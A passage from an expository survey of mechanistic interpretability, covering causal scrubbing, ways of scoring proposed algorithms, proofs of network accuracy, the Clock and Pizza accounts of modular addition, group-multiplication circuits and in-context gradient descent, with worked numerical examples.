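The worst-case distance barely improves on the exact definition when outputs don't come in degrees. Alpaca answers "Yes" or "No", so the distance between two answers is either 0 or 1. A single failed swap gives the largest possible distance, and Alpaca gets the same score as a network with random weights. The average distance did separate the two-check algorithm from the alternative algorithms. One way to make the worst case more informative is to compare the probabilities that the network assigns to its answers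 instead of the answers themselves.

### Causal scrubbing

Interchange interventions change a value and check whether the answer changes as predicted. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) instead makes replacements that should not affect how well the network performs if the hypothesis is right.

One of its test cases is a small transformer that judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced. According to the hypothesis, two attention heads check that the string has as many opening as closing parentheses and begins with an opening one. A third head checks that the nesting depth never falls below zero. In "())(", for example, the depth falls below zero after the third character.

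Suppose the network reads "(()", which is unbalanced. The depth never falls below zero in this string or in "()()". If the hypothesis is right, the network should still answer "unbalanced" after the third head's activations are replaced with those from "()()", because the other check fails. Activations that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant can come from any string. The procedure starts at the output and works backwards through the network, making as many of these replacements as the hypothesis permits. A single run therefore combines activations from many strings.

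Researchers often test whether a part of a network matters by setting its activations to zero or to their average. Redwood Research objects that the network may never produce these values, so a drop in performance could come from the strange value rather than the missing information. Substituting activations from a randomly chosen input keeps the values in their usual range while removing information about the current input.

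To score the hypothesis, the researcher compares the network's average performance before and after scrubbing. One can express the result as the percentage of loss recovered, where the loss is a measure of error:

$$\frac{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{original}}} \times 100$$

Here $L_{\text{random}}$ is the loss after shuffling the network's answers among the inputs. If the original loss is 0.2, the shuffled loss is 1.2 and the scrubbed loss is 0.4, the hypothesis recovers 80 percent of the loss. The figure can be negative or greater than 100 percent, so it isn't a true proportion.

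Scrubbing is a demanding test because it checks the whole hypothesis at once, but a hypothesis can score well and still be wrong or uninformative. The score compares averages, so improvements can cancel out damage. If a network gets 90 of 100 strings right, and scrubbing makes five right answers wrong and five wrong answers right, its accuracy is still 90 percent even though ten answers have changed. A vague hypothesis can also score well because it allows few replacements. If a researcher claims that a head's activations carry the entire string, only activations from the same string can replace them, so the replacement changes nothing.

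Scrubbing tests whether inputs that give a variable the same value are interchangeable. Redwood Research acknowledges that this is a weaker claim than the hypothesis itself, and that scrubbing can't rule out every incorrect hypothesis. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out that scrubbing never intervenes on the algorithm and uses it only to select the replacement inputs. Scrubbing therefore doesn't check whether changing a variable from true to false has the effect that the algorithm predicts, whereas interchange interventions do.

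### Summing three numbers

A middling score is hard to interpret. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ask whether an algorithm that passes 70 percent of swaps is mostly right or could be completely misleading. They trained GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, to add three numbers $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ from 1 to 10. It learned to do this perfectly, so wrong answers could not explain any mismatch between the model and a proposed algorithm.

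The researchers tested seven simple algorithms for adding three numbers, each with one intermediate value. That value is one of the input numbers in three of the algorithms, the sum of two inputs in another three, and the sum of all three inputs in the last. For example, one algorithm first adds $X$ and $Y$, so its intermediate value is 6 for 4 + 2 + 8 and 12 for 3 + 9 + 7. Replacing the 6 with the 12 in the first calculation should change the answer from 14 to 20.

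At each layer, Pîslar and colleagues looked for a part of the activations that behaved like the intermediate value, using the kind of rotation that Wu and colleagues used for Alpaca. Up to layer 4, they could locate each of the three numbers with high accuracy, so the network had not yet begun to add. At layer 11, only the complete sum remained. Between these layers, the accuracies changed gradually. The algorithm that adds $X$ and $Y$ first did better than those that begin with another pair, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and has no access to $Z$ when it processes $Y$. But it was only partly accurate at these layers, as were all the others except the one that stores the complete sum.

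That algorithm, which Pîslar and colleagues call the trivial model, had perfect accuracy at every layer. But it doesn't explain how the network adds, because its intermediate value is already the answer, so it fits any method that gets the right result.

They suggest that at the middle layers the network is at different stages of the calculation for different inputs. They therefore combine several algorithms into one that uses, say, the $X + Y$ algorithm for some inputs, the separate number $Z$ for others, and the trivial model for the rest. The strength of such a hypothesis is the share of inputs that it doesn't leave to the trivial model:

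$$\text{strength} = 1 - \frac{\text{inputs left to the trivial model}}{\text{all inputs}}$$

To find a good combination, they ran swaps in both directions between every pair of the 1,000 inputs. For each algorithm, they sorted the inputs by how many of their swaps succeeded, then added them to a group one at a time as long as the average accuracy of swaps within the group stayed above a chosen threshold. They assigned the largest group of inputs to its algorithm and repeated the procedure on the remaining inputs.

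Strength trades off against faithfulness. A researcher can always reach perfect accuracy by leaving every input to the trivial model, or full strength by accepting more failed swaps. At layer 7, combined algorithms explained more inputs than single ones when the threshold was between 0.9 and 1, but had no advantage at 0.8.

The results were similar for a second task, in which GPT-2 small evaluated logical expressions such as "not (X and not Y)". At layer 10, no single algorithm in one group explained more than half of the 64 possible inputs with perfect accuracy, while a combination of two explained 75 percent. Another combination explained 88 percent. At a threshold of 0.8, every algorithm explained all the inputs, so a score of 0.8 could not show which of them was right. For Alpaca, the same threshold would have ruled out both rivals of the two-check algorithm, because the rivals scored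 0.70 and 0.72. How informative a score is therefore depends on how well the alternatives do on the same task.

If a combined algorithm has perfect accuracy, the claim that the network implements it seems close to literally true on part of the domain, but two features of the procedure weaken this conclusion. First, the accuracy covers only swaps within a group. If 1,000 inputs fall into two groups of 500, there are 499,000 swaps within the groups and 500,000 between them, so the accuracy leaves out more than half of all possible swaps. Second, the researchers chose the groups based on which swaps succeeded, so the inputs in a group may not share any property that predicts whether a new input belongs to it. The digit network that fails on sums of 16 or more is different, because a short rule identifies the inputs on which it is exact.

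### Inputs outside the test

A good score on a random sample supports a conclusion about untested cases from the same source. Suppose 1,000 randomly chosen swaps all succeed. If 0.3 percent of all swaps failed, the chance of this would be $0.997^{1000}$, or about 5 percent, so the true failure rate is probably below 0.3 percent, though it may not be zero. A smaller sample can easily miss errors. Each of the digit networks is wrong on 6 percent of pairs, but a test of 20 random pairs has a 29 percent chance of finding no errors, since $0.94^{20} \approx 0.29$.

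The calculation applies only to cases from the same source as the tests. A researcher who tested the second digit network only on digits from 0 to 7 would find no errors, however many tests they ran, and would not learn what the network does with 9 + 9.

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues showed in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) that this is a practical problem. They simplified the internal representations of trained transformers, for example by grouping similar activations together, and compared each simplified model with the original. The two agreed closely on data like the training data, but less closely on new kinds of data, such as parentheses nested more deeply than any in training. In some cases only the original handled the new data, and in others the simplified model did better, so someone who relied on the simplified model could underestimate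 or overestimate what the network can do.

Evidence also suggests that knowing a network's mechanism helps predict its behavior on unfamiliar inputs. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) used internal variables with a known causal role in how a language model does a task to predict whether its answers would be correct. One method checks whether these variables still play that role on a new prompt, and another makes predictions from their values. On prompts unlike the original ones, both did better than methods that use internal features without regard to their causal role. This supports using interventions to test claims of implementation, although predicting whether an answer is right is easier than showing that the network still follows the same algorithm.

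In a more recent and less encouraging study, *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviours of language models and edited the prompts to find out what caused them. They then asked AI agents to predict the outcomes of these experiments. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript. This suggests that reading activations without already knowing the mechanism may add little to what a careful reader can learn from the text. The result is compatible with that of Huang and colleagues, who began with tasks whose mechanism they had already worked out.

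### Checking each step and proving the result

An algorithm is a series of steps, so researchers can also measure how well each step matches the network. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2025), Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues set out axioms that a good interpretation should approximately satisfy. Some require the description to agree with the network at each step, and others require that replacing one of the network's steps with the described step doesn't change the final output. The researchers applied the axioms to a transformer trained to decide whether a list of either-or conditions can all be true together.

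Checking each step gives some assurance about the whole, but overall agreement can be noticeably lower than agreement at each step. Suppose an algorithm has four steps and each one, given what the network has actually computed so far, agrees with the network on at least 95 percent of inputs. All four steps then agree with the network on at least 80 percent of inputs, and the worst case occurs when each step fails on a different 5 percent.

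Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, set a worst-case limit on the parts. In their definition, a person must be able to reconstruct each part of the network from its explanation, and every reconstruction must be within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of the original. If the tolerance is zero, the reconstructed parts together reproduce the network's behaviour. With a positive tolerance, the errors can grow. If each of four steps doubles any error it receives and adds up to 0.01 of its own, the final error can be as large as

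$$0.01 \times (1 + 2 + 4 + 8) = 0.15$$

Gauderis and colleagues also let the researcher choose which data the tolerance applies to, so even this stricter standard is relative to a domain.

A proof can cover every input in a domain without testing each one. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues proved a minimum accuracy for small transformers trained to find the largest of several numbers. The most direct proof runs the network on every possible input, which is slow but requires no understanding of how the network works. They found that shorter proofs relied on that understanding, and that a more faithful account of the mechanism gave a guarantee closer to the network's real accuracy.

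A simple example shows how such a proof works. Suppose a network adds two digits $a$ and $b$ by computing $1.02a + 1.02b$ and rounding to the nearest whole number. Before rounding, it is off by $0.02(a + b)$. The largest possible sum is 18, so the error is at most 0.36. This is less than 0.5, so rounding always removes it, and the network is right on all 100 pairs. The same argument covers any two whole numbers that add up to 24 or less. At 25, the error reaches 0.5, and rounding may no longer remove it. A score of 100 percent on the digits would not reveal this limit.

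Real networks are rarely this simple. Suppose the network also adds a small quantity $r$ that nobody has explained. If a researcher can show that $r$ is always between −0.1 and 0.1, the total error is at most 0.46 and the proof still works. If the researcher can only show that $r$ is between −0.2 and 0.2, the proof has to allow for an error of up to 0.56 and fails, even if the network is right on every pair. Gross and colleagues identified this as a main obstacle to their approach, because small errors without apparent structure add up and make the guarantee much weaker than the network's actual performance.

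## Which algorithm do networks trained on modular addition implement?

Modular addition means adding two numbers and taking the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, the modulus. On a twelve-hour clock, which has a modulus of 12, three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. In 2023, researchers reported that a small network does these sums by rotating points around a circle, and many others have since re-examined the claim. Researchers can run such a network on every possible sum, so their disagreements aren't due to a lack of data.

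### Adding by rotation

Suppose the numbers 0 to 6 are spaced evenly around a circle, with each number $a$ at the angle $2\pi a/7$. Adding two numbers modulo 7 then means adding their angles. The number 3 is at about 154 degrees and 5 is at about 257 degrees. The total is about 411 degrees, a full turn plus 51 degrees, which is the position of 1.

A network can store a point on the circle as two coordinates, the cosine and sine of its angle. Write $w$ for $2\pi/7$. Two identities from trigonometry give the coordinates of the sum:

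$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

The coordinates of 3 are (−0.901, 0.434) and those of 5 are (−0.223, −0.975). Applying the identities to these gives (0.623, 0.782), the coordinates of 1.

The last step gives every candidate answer $c$ the score $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which for 3 + 5 is $\cos(2\pi(8-c)/7)$. The score is highest when $c$ is 1, because the angle is then a full turn. A network can also run the same procedure at other frequencies, which means multiplying every angle by a whole number $k$, and add up the scores:

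| Candidate $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for $k = 1$ | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Score for $k = 2$ | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Sum | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

The right answer scores 0.38 higher than the next-best answer with one frequency and 1.60 higher with two. Extra frequencies matter more when the modulus is large. With a modulus of 113, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35.

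### The original evidence

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 units in its middle layer to add numbers modulo 113. They trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorized these but failed on the other pairs until about 10,000 passes through the training data. Its accuracy on them then rose to nearly 100 percent. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

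One can write any list of 113 numbers as a sum of waves, but most lists need waves of every frequency. The activations that represent this network's inputs needed only six, and the later parts of the network made significant use of only five of those: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. In the middle layer, Nanda and colleagues found ten directions, two for each frequency $k$, along which either $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ or $\sin(w_k(a+b))$, with $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, explained between 93.2 and 98.2 percent of the variance in the activations. A weighted sum of five terms of the form $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ explained 95 percent of the variance in the final scores.

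They also deleted parts of the network's calculation. Removing any of the five frequencies from the final scores made the network significantly worse, while removing everything else from the scores reduced its loss by 70 percent. Keeping only the ten directions in the middle layer halved the loss. Removing those directions raised it to 5.27, above the 4.73 that guessing would give.

Nanda and colleagues wrote that they had fully reverse-engineered the algorithm, but their account was incomplete. It left 5 percent of the variance in the scores unexplained, and 79 of the 512 middle units did not fit it well. A direct connection around the middle layer also had a small effect, since removing it raised the loss from $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ to $9.1 \times 10^{-7}$ without changing the accuracy. The largest gap was in the middle layer, where they had shown that the right cosines and sines came out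 but not how the units produced them.

If implementing the rotation algorithm requires producing exactly its scores, the claim that this network implements it is literally false. But the part of the network's scores that the algorithm doesn't account for doesn't seem to help the network get right answers, since deleting most of it lowered the network's loss. This makes the algorithm a good minimalist idealization, one that keeps only what makes a difference.

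Four other networks with the same design, trained from different random starting weights, also added by rotation. Each used only three or four frequencies, and the frequencies differed between networks. These networks all implement the same algorithm unless the choice of frequencies is part of the algorithm.

Nanda and colleagues also found that the rotation mechanism formed gradually, well before the network's accuracy on new pairs rose. For thousands of training steps, the network contained both this mechanism and its memorized answers, and it generalized only when training removed the memorized answers. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) argues for the same order of events in a simpler network that adds modulo 97. A network can therefore contain a mechanism for a task without performing the task well.

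### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked in *The Clock and the Pizza* whether other networks also learn the rotation algorithm, which they call the Clock. They trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59. One was standard, like Nanda and colleagues', and the other had constant attention, so it always gave both inputs the same weight. Both learned to place the numbers on circles, but only the standard transformer used the Clock.

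The Clock requires multiplying the coordinates of one input by those of the other, which attention can do. Without attention, the network used a procedure Zhong and colleagues named the Pizza. It takes the midpoint between the two inputs' points on the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can find the sum from the line the midpoint is on. The regions closest to each line look like slices of a pizza.

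The midpoint's distance from the centre depends on how far apart the inputs are, and this distance multiplies the score:

$$\text{Pizza score} = \left|\cos\left(\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

For example, four sums that equal 1 modulo 7 get different scores for the right answer:

| Sum | Clock score | Pizza score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 + 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
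| 3 + 5 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 6 + 2 | 1.00 | 0.22 |

With an even modulus, the method can fail completely. On a clock face, 1 is opposite 7, and 2 is opposite 8. The midpoint of each pair is the centre, so the network can't distinguish the two pairs, although their sums are 8 and 10.

Zhong and colleagues tested for this difference in several ways. One measure compares how sensitive a score is to small changes in each of the two inputs. The Pizza treats the inputs symmetrically, and by this measure the network with constant attention was 99.37 percent symmetric, compared with 33.36 percent for the standard one. They also isolated each of three circles in the constant-attention network and compared the resulting scores with both formulas. The Pizza formula explained more than 99 percent of the variance for each circle, and the Clock formula about 75 percent.

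The Clock formula's 75 percent would have looked like reasonable support for the Clock if nobody had thought of the Pizza. The original claim still holds for networks with ordinary attention like the one Nanda and colleagues studied, but it is true of only some of the networks trained on modular addition.

Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of attention between the two designs. Networks with stronger attention tended to learn the Clock, and those with weaker attention the Pizza. The boundary was fairly sharp and also depended on the network's width. They suggest that networks near the boundary may be hybrids, in which some circles work as Clocks and others as Pizzas. Many networks also combine several imperfect copies of one method. The Pizza network got 32.8 percent of sums right when restricted to one circle and 91.4 percent with three. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*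 (2026) warns that singular phrases like "the addition circuit" hide something important, which in this case is that the network needs several circles to get the sums right.

Some networks may use neither method. Only 34.31 percent of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained met their criterion for circular representations, as did about 6 to 12 percent of those with two to four layers. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later analysis. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026), however, calls circular structure a robust regularity and cites seven studies in support. The two findings may be compatible, because Zhong and colleagues' criterion requires the four main directions of variation to be almost perfect waves. A network with one clean circle and some irregular structure would fail it.

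### How the middle layer computes

Zhong and colleagues ran the middle layer of a Pizza network on every input and found that it doubles the midpoint's angle. They suggested that it might do this using absolute values, which are easy to build from units that replace negative numbers with zero, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is roughly $\cos 2t$ for any angle $t$. The approximation is exact at 0 and 45 degrees, but at 30 degrees it gives 0.37 instead of 0.5. The circuits they observed were more complicated than this explanation.

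Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, found a better explanation. Each unit in the middle layer responds mainly to one frequency and has its own phase, a fixed angle $\phi$ that it adds to the incoming one. The phase of its output weights is almost exactly twice this angle, and the phases of the units for a given frequency are spread fairly evenly around the circle. Adding up such units is a way of estimating the area under a curve with thin rectangles. Each unit supplies one rectangle, and the exact area is

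$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathsf{ReLU}\left[\cos\left(\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2} + \phi\right)\right]\cos(w_k c + 2\phi)\, d\phi = \frac{2}{3}\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

Apart from the constant $2/3$, this is the score the rotation algorithm requires. A finite number of units gives only an estimate of the area. When $a$, $b$ and $c$ are all zero, the exact area is 0.667. Eight evenly spaced units would give 0.785 (18 percent too high), sixteen would give 0.693, and thirty-two 0.673.

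In Norton's terms, the idealization here is a layer with infinitely many units. Unlike the infinitely large sphere, this layer corresponds to a well-defined mathematical object, the integral, and one can calculate how much a real layer differs from the integral. Yip and colleagues used this to prove bounds on the real layer's error without running it on every pair of inputs. They also confirmed the pattern in 150 other transformers.

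Yip and colleagues also revised the Pizza claim. The overall scores of supposed Pizza networks had turned out to be closer to the Clock formula than to the Pizza formula. The researchers traced this to additional frequencies, each twice one of the main ones, which help when the inputs are nearly opposite and the Pizza does badly. Zhong and colleagues had noticed extra circles at these doubled frequencies but thought they played no significant role in the network's final answers. The Pizza formula therefore describes the individual main circles well but doesn't fully describe the whole network.

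### Multiplying permutations

Addition modulo 7 is an example of a group, which is a set of operations where doing one and then another always has the same effect as a single operation in the set, one operation changes nothing, and every operation can be undone by an operation in the set. The 120 ways to rearrange five cards also form a group, called $S_5$. Unlike in addition, the order matters, since swapping the first and second cards and then the second and third gives a different result from making the same swaps in the opposite order.

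In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that networks handle all such tasks with one general algorithm. It assigns a matrix $\rho(a)$ to each operation $a$, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined operation. For modular addition, these matrices are rotations, and the algorithm reduces to the one that Nanda and colleagues described. For a general group, it looks up $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiplies them to get $\rho(ab)$, and scores each candidate answer $c$ by the trace of $\rho(abc^{-1})$. The trace is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal, and $c^{-1}$ is the operation that undoes $c$. If $c$ is the right answer, $abc^{-1}$ changes nothing, and the trace is at its highest.

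In one common choice of matrices for $S_5$, the trace is the number of cards left in place minus one. The right answer therefore scores 4, and an answer one swap away from it scores 2.

Chughtai and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer on $S_5$. The traces for two sets of matrices explained 84.8 percent of the variance in its scores, and replacing the scores with this approximation reduced the loss by 70 percent. They also reported finding the entries of $\rho(ab)$ in the hidden layer. Networks with different designs and trained on different groups used the same general algorithm, but they differed in which sets of matrices they used and in how many sets they used.

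Stander, Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) and came to a different conclusion. Suppose someone shuffles five cards twice and wants to know whether the card that starts in place 5 ends up in place 1. The first shuffle moves that card to place $n$, and the second moves whatever is in place $m$ to place 1, so the card ends up in place 1 exactly when $m = n$. A unit can test this by adding two numbers. The first is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 when $m$ is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, respectively, and the second is −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 for the same values of $n$. The total is zero only if $m$ and $n$ are equal.

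A single unit can miss a mismatch because it replaces negative totals with zero. If $m$ is 2 and $n$ is 4, the total is 4 and the unit signals a mismatch. If $m$ is 4 and $n$ is 2, the total is −4, so the unit outputs zero, as it does for a match. The network needs a second unit with the signs reversed to detect this case. Twenty-five such tests, one for each card and place, are enough to identify any rearrangement. The 24 rearrangements that pass a given test form a coset, which is one of the equal-sized blocks into which a subgroup divides the whole group.

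In 128 networks trained on $S_5$ and 100 trained on $S_6$, more than 99 percent of units varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall, and most barely varied within them. In 126 of the $S_5$ networks, removing the few units without this pattern had no effect on accuracy. Stander and colleagues also predicted that reversing the signs of both inputs to the hidden units would do no harm, but that reversing only one would ruin the answers. Accuracy was 100 percent with both reversed and 0 percent with one reversed. They found no evidence that the network multiplies matrices, except in the trivial case where each matrix is a single number.

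The scores alone could not settle the dispute. If a network scores each candidate by counting the cards that the candidate puts in the same place as the right answer does, the score is always one more than the trace. Stander and colleagues proved a more general version of this connection, so Chughtai and colleagues' 84.8 percent is evidence for both accounts.

### Testing both accounts by proof

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found both accounts incomplete. (Wilson Wu is not the Wu who led the study of Alpaca.) They tried to turn each account into a proof of a network's accuracy, an approach Gross and Agrawal had used in their work on finding the largest number. They built an idealized network that follows the account exactly, then calculated how far the right answer's score exceeds the highest score of any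 wrong answer. In the proof, they counted an answer as right only if the real network's scores were too close to the idealized ones to erase that margin.

The coset account could not guarantee an accuracy above 0 percent for any of the 100 networks trained on $S_5$, although testing every input gave an average accuracy of 100 percent. It describes when the two numbers entering a unit should cancel, but many different numbers would do this, and some would make the network fail. It also gives little detail about how later weights should use the result. Similarly, Chughtai and colleagues' account did not explain how units that replace negative numbers with zero could multiply matrices.

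Wu and colleagues proposed a third account that incorporates what both groups had observed. For $S_5$, the main set of matrices acts on four-dimensional space, and every matrix rearranges the same five evenly spaced vectors, like the cards. A complete circuit has one unit for each of the 25 ordered pairs of these vectors. A unit's input depends only on where a matrix sends one vector, so it is the same for every rearrangement in a coset, as Stander and colleagues found. It also comes from a single set of matrices, as Chughtai and colleagues found. Wu and colleagues proved that a unit's input has both properties exactly when it has the form they describe.

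Their account also explains why networks learn one four-dimensional set of matrices for $S_5$ much more often than another of the same size, a pattern that had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. A complete circuit needs only 25 units for the more common set but 100 for the other, which has at least ten vectors to rearrange.

Using the new account, Wu and colleagues could guarantee an accuracy of at least 95 percent for 45 of the 100 networks, in about a third of the time it took to test every input. They could not guarantee any accuracy for roughly half of the networks. When they inspected these, they found that many deviated from the account. For example, some lacked units for certain pairs of vectors and may have been estimating a sum in the way that Yip and colleagues described.

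Networks use matrices of this kind at a coarse level of description, but the claim that they multiply these matrices as a separate step remains unsupported. Stander and colleagues were right about individual units but wrong to claim that they had completely reverse-engineered the networks. Wu and colleagues' account is true of only some networks, as they state.

They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network to which the coset account could not apply, and got qualitatively similar results. The interventions could have shown that the account was wrong, but the account's passing them was only weak evidence that it was right. With the proofs, by contrast, a high guarantee strongly supports an account, but a guarantee of zero may only mean that the proof's bound was too loose.

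### One algorithm or several?

Two papers from 2025 argue that the differences among modular addition networks are more superficial than they seemed. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that Clock and Pizza networks share an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem implies, for example, that the remainders after division by 3 and by 5 determine any number from 0 to 14. If the remainders are 2 and 3, the number is 8. A prime modulus such as 59 can't be split into smaller factors like this, but each frequency can still narrow down the answer. In the table for 3 + 5, frequency 1 gives positive scores to 0, 1 and 2, while frequency 2 gives positive scores to 1, 4 and 5. Only 1 is in both sets. These sets are approximate cosets, with gradual rather than sharp boundaries.

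This description applies whether a network gets its scores by multiplying coordinates or by finding midpoints, because it leaves out the step on which the Clock and the Pizza differ. Leaving the comparisons out of a description of bubble sort would similarly make it harder to distinguish from other sorting methods. The description is still informative about how the network works, since a table of memorized answers would not fit it.

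Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, deny that the Clock and the Pizza are distinct circuits. They grouped all the units in each learned representation, rather than examining units one at a time, and studied the shape that the group's activations form. Across hundreds of circuits, these shapes were equivalent in networks with ordinary attention and networks with constant attention. They conclude that both designs implement the same algorithm.

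Zhong and colleagues still measured large differences between their Clock and Pizza networks in how symmetrically they treated the inputs and in how much their scores depended on the difference between the inputs. Whether we say the networks implement two algorithms or one algorithm in two ways depends on the purpose, as Blass and colleagues argued about Euclid's algorithm. The distinction matters for predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong, because isolating one circle made the Pizza network fail at particular differences between the inputs and had no such effect on the Clock network. The shared description is more useful for explaining why both networks use circles at several frequencies.

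More recent work has extended the rotation claim to other systems. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the waves in two-layer networks to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which training amplifies components that happened to start out well. This would help explain why networks with different starting weights end up with different frequencies. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that a network that adds numbers shown as images, and produces its answer as an image, combines waves using the same trigonometric identities.

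According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), the same rotation algorithm also fits networks trained on modular multiplication. Earlier studies found that these networks used waves of all frequencies, which suggested a different and less interpretable algorithm. But multiplying numbers can amount to adding exponents. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 6 is $3^3$ and 4 is $3^4$, 6 × 4 is $3^7$. This equals $3^1$ because $3^6$ is 1, and 24 does leave a remainder of 3. Multiplying modulo 7 therefore amounts to adding exponents modulo 6. When one orders the numbers by exponent instead of by size, the network's activations need only a few frequencies.

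As in Miller's weather example, a change of vocabulary made a complicated pattern simple. The earlier studies had described the waves correctly, but the conclusion that multiplication uses a fundamentally different algorithm was false. The new vocabulary follows from the structure of multiplication, so it was not chosen arbitrarily to produce a match.

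## Do language models run the algorithms attributed to them?

Researchers have attributed simple algorithms to language models, which train on text of every kind, as well as to networks that do only modular addition. According to these claims, language models learn from the examples in a prompt by gradient descent, continue repeated text by looking up what came next last time, and add numbers using trigonometry. The evidence comes from networks ranging from a single layer to billions of weights, so a claim may be true of a small network but false of a language model.

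### Gradient descent inside a prompt

A language model that reads "sea: mer, dog: chien, house:" will probably continue with "maison". It picks up the task from the examples while its weights stay the same, an ability researchers call in-context learning. This is puzzling because networks normally learn by changing their weights. One proposed explanation is that the model runs gradient descent on the examples while it processes the prompt.

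The claim that a language model runs gradient descent could mean three things. A type of network *could implement* gradient descent if some choice of weights makes it carry out the procedure. A trained network *behaves like* gradient descent if the two give similar answers. It *implements* gradient descent if its internal steps also correspond to the steps of the procedure.

Most of the evidence comes from linear regression, a simple task. A prompt contains pairs of numbers, $(x_1, y_1), (x_2, y_2), \dots$, followed by a new input $x$ without its $y$. Within a prompt, every $y$ is the same multiple $w$ of its $x$, but $w$ changes from prompt to prompt. In the experiments, $x$ is a list of numbers, each with its own multiplier. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that this setting deliberately leaves out the meaning of language.

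With $N$ examples, one step of gradient descent changes the current guess for $w$ to

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(wx_i - y_i)\,x_i$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), so the right value of $w$ is 2. Starting from $w = 0$ with a learning rate of 0.3, one step gives $w = 0.15 \times (2 \times 1 + 4 \times 2) = 1.5$. For a new input of 3, the right answer is 6, and the prediction is 4.5 after one step and 5.625 after two.

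Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that a single attention layer can make the same prediction. Attention compares the current position with other positions in the prompt and adds up the information stored there, giving more weight to closer matches. Standard attention uses softmax to turn the comparisons into weights that add up to 1. Linear attention leaves this step out. With suitable weights, its output for a new input $x$ is

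$$\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i \cdot x)$$

For the two examples above, this is $0.15 \times (2 \times 3 + 4 \times 6) = 4.5$, which equals the prediction after one step of gradient descent.

The two calculations multiply in different orders. Gradient descent first computes the value 1.5 from the examples and then multiplies it by 3. Attention can first multiply each $x_i$ by 3, so the value 1.5 need not appear anywhere. A layer that matches this construction perfectly therefore implements gradient descent if all that matters is how the examples affect the prediction, but not if implementing it requires storing an updated weight.

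A construction shows only what a network could implement. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) points out that transformers need specific weights to carry out such algorithms, and that whether training finds them is a separate question. There are similar constructions for other algorithms. For example, *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proves that transformers with linear attention can approximate a faster method on a classification task.

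### What small networks learn

Von Oswald and colleagues also trained a single linear-attention layer and compared it with the construction on 10,000 new tasks. In most of their experiments, each prompt had ten examples, each with ten input numbers and one output. The two had the same average error, and their predictions were almost identical. Both did worse in the same way when the inputs came from a wider range than in training.

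The researchers also compared the weights. After correcting for a difference in scale, they averaged the trained weights with the constructed ones, and the error stayed the same. They concluded that training had approximately found the construction. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) helps explain why by proving that a single layer of linear attention can do no better than one step of gradient descent on this kind of task.

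For this one-layer network, then, there is good evidence that it implements one step of gradient descent, at least for someone who doesn't require a stored weight. But the claim in the paper's title is about transformers in general, and even slightly deeper networks departed from the algorithm. Networks with two and five layers did better than two and five steps of plain gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues could match them only with a variant they called GD++, which transforms the inputs at each step:

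$$x_j \leftarrow (I - \gamma XX^\top)\,x_j$$

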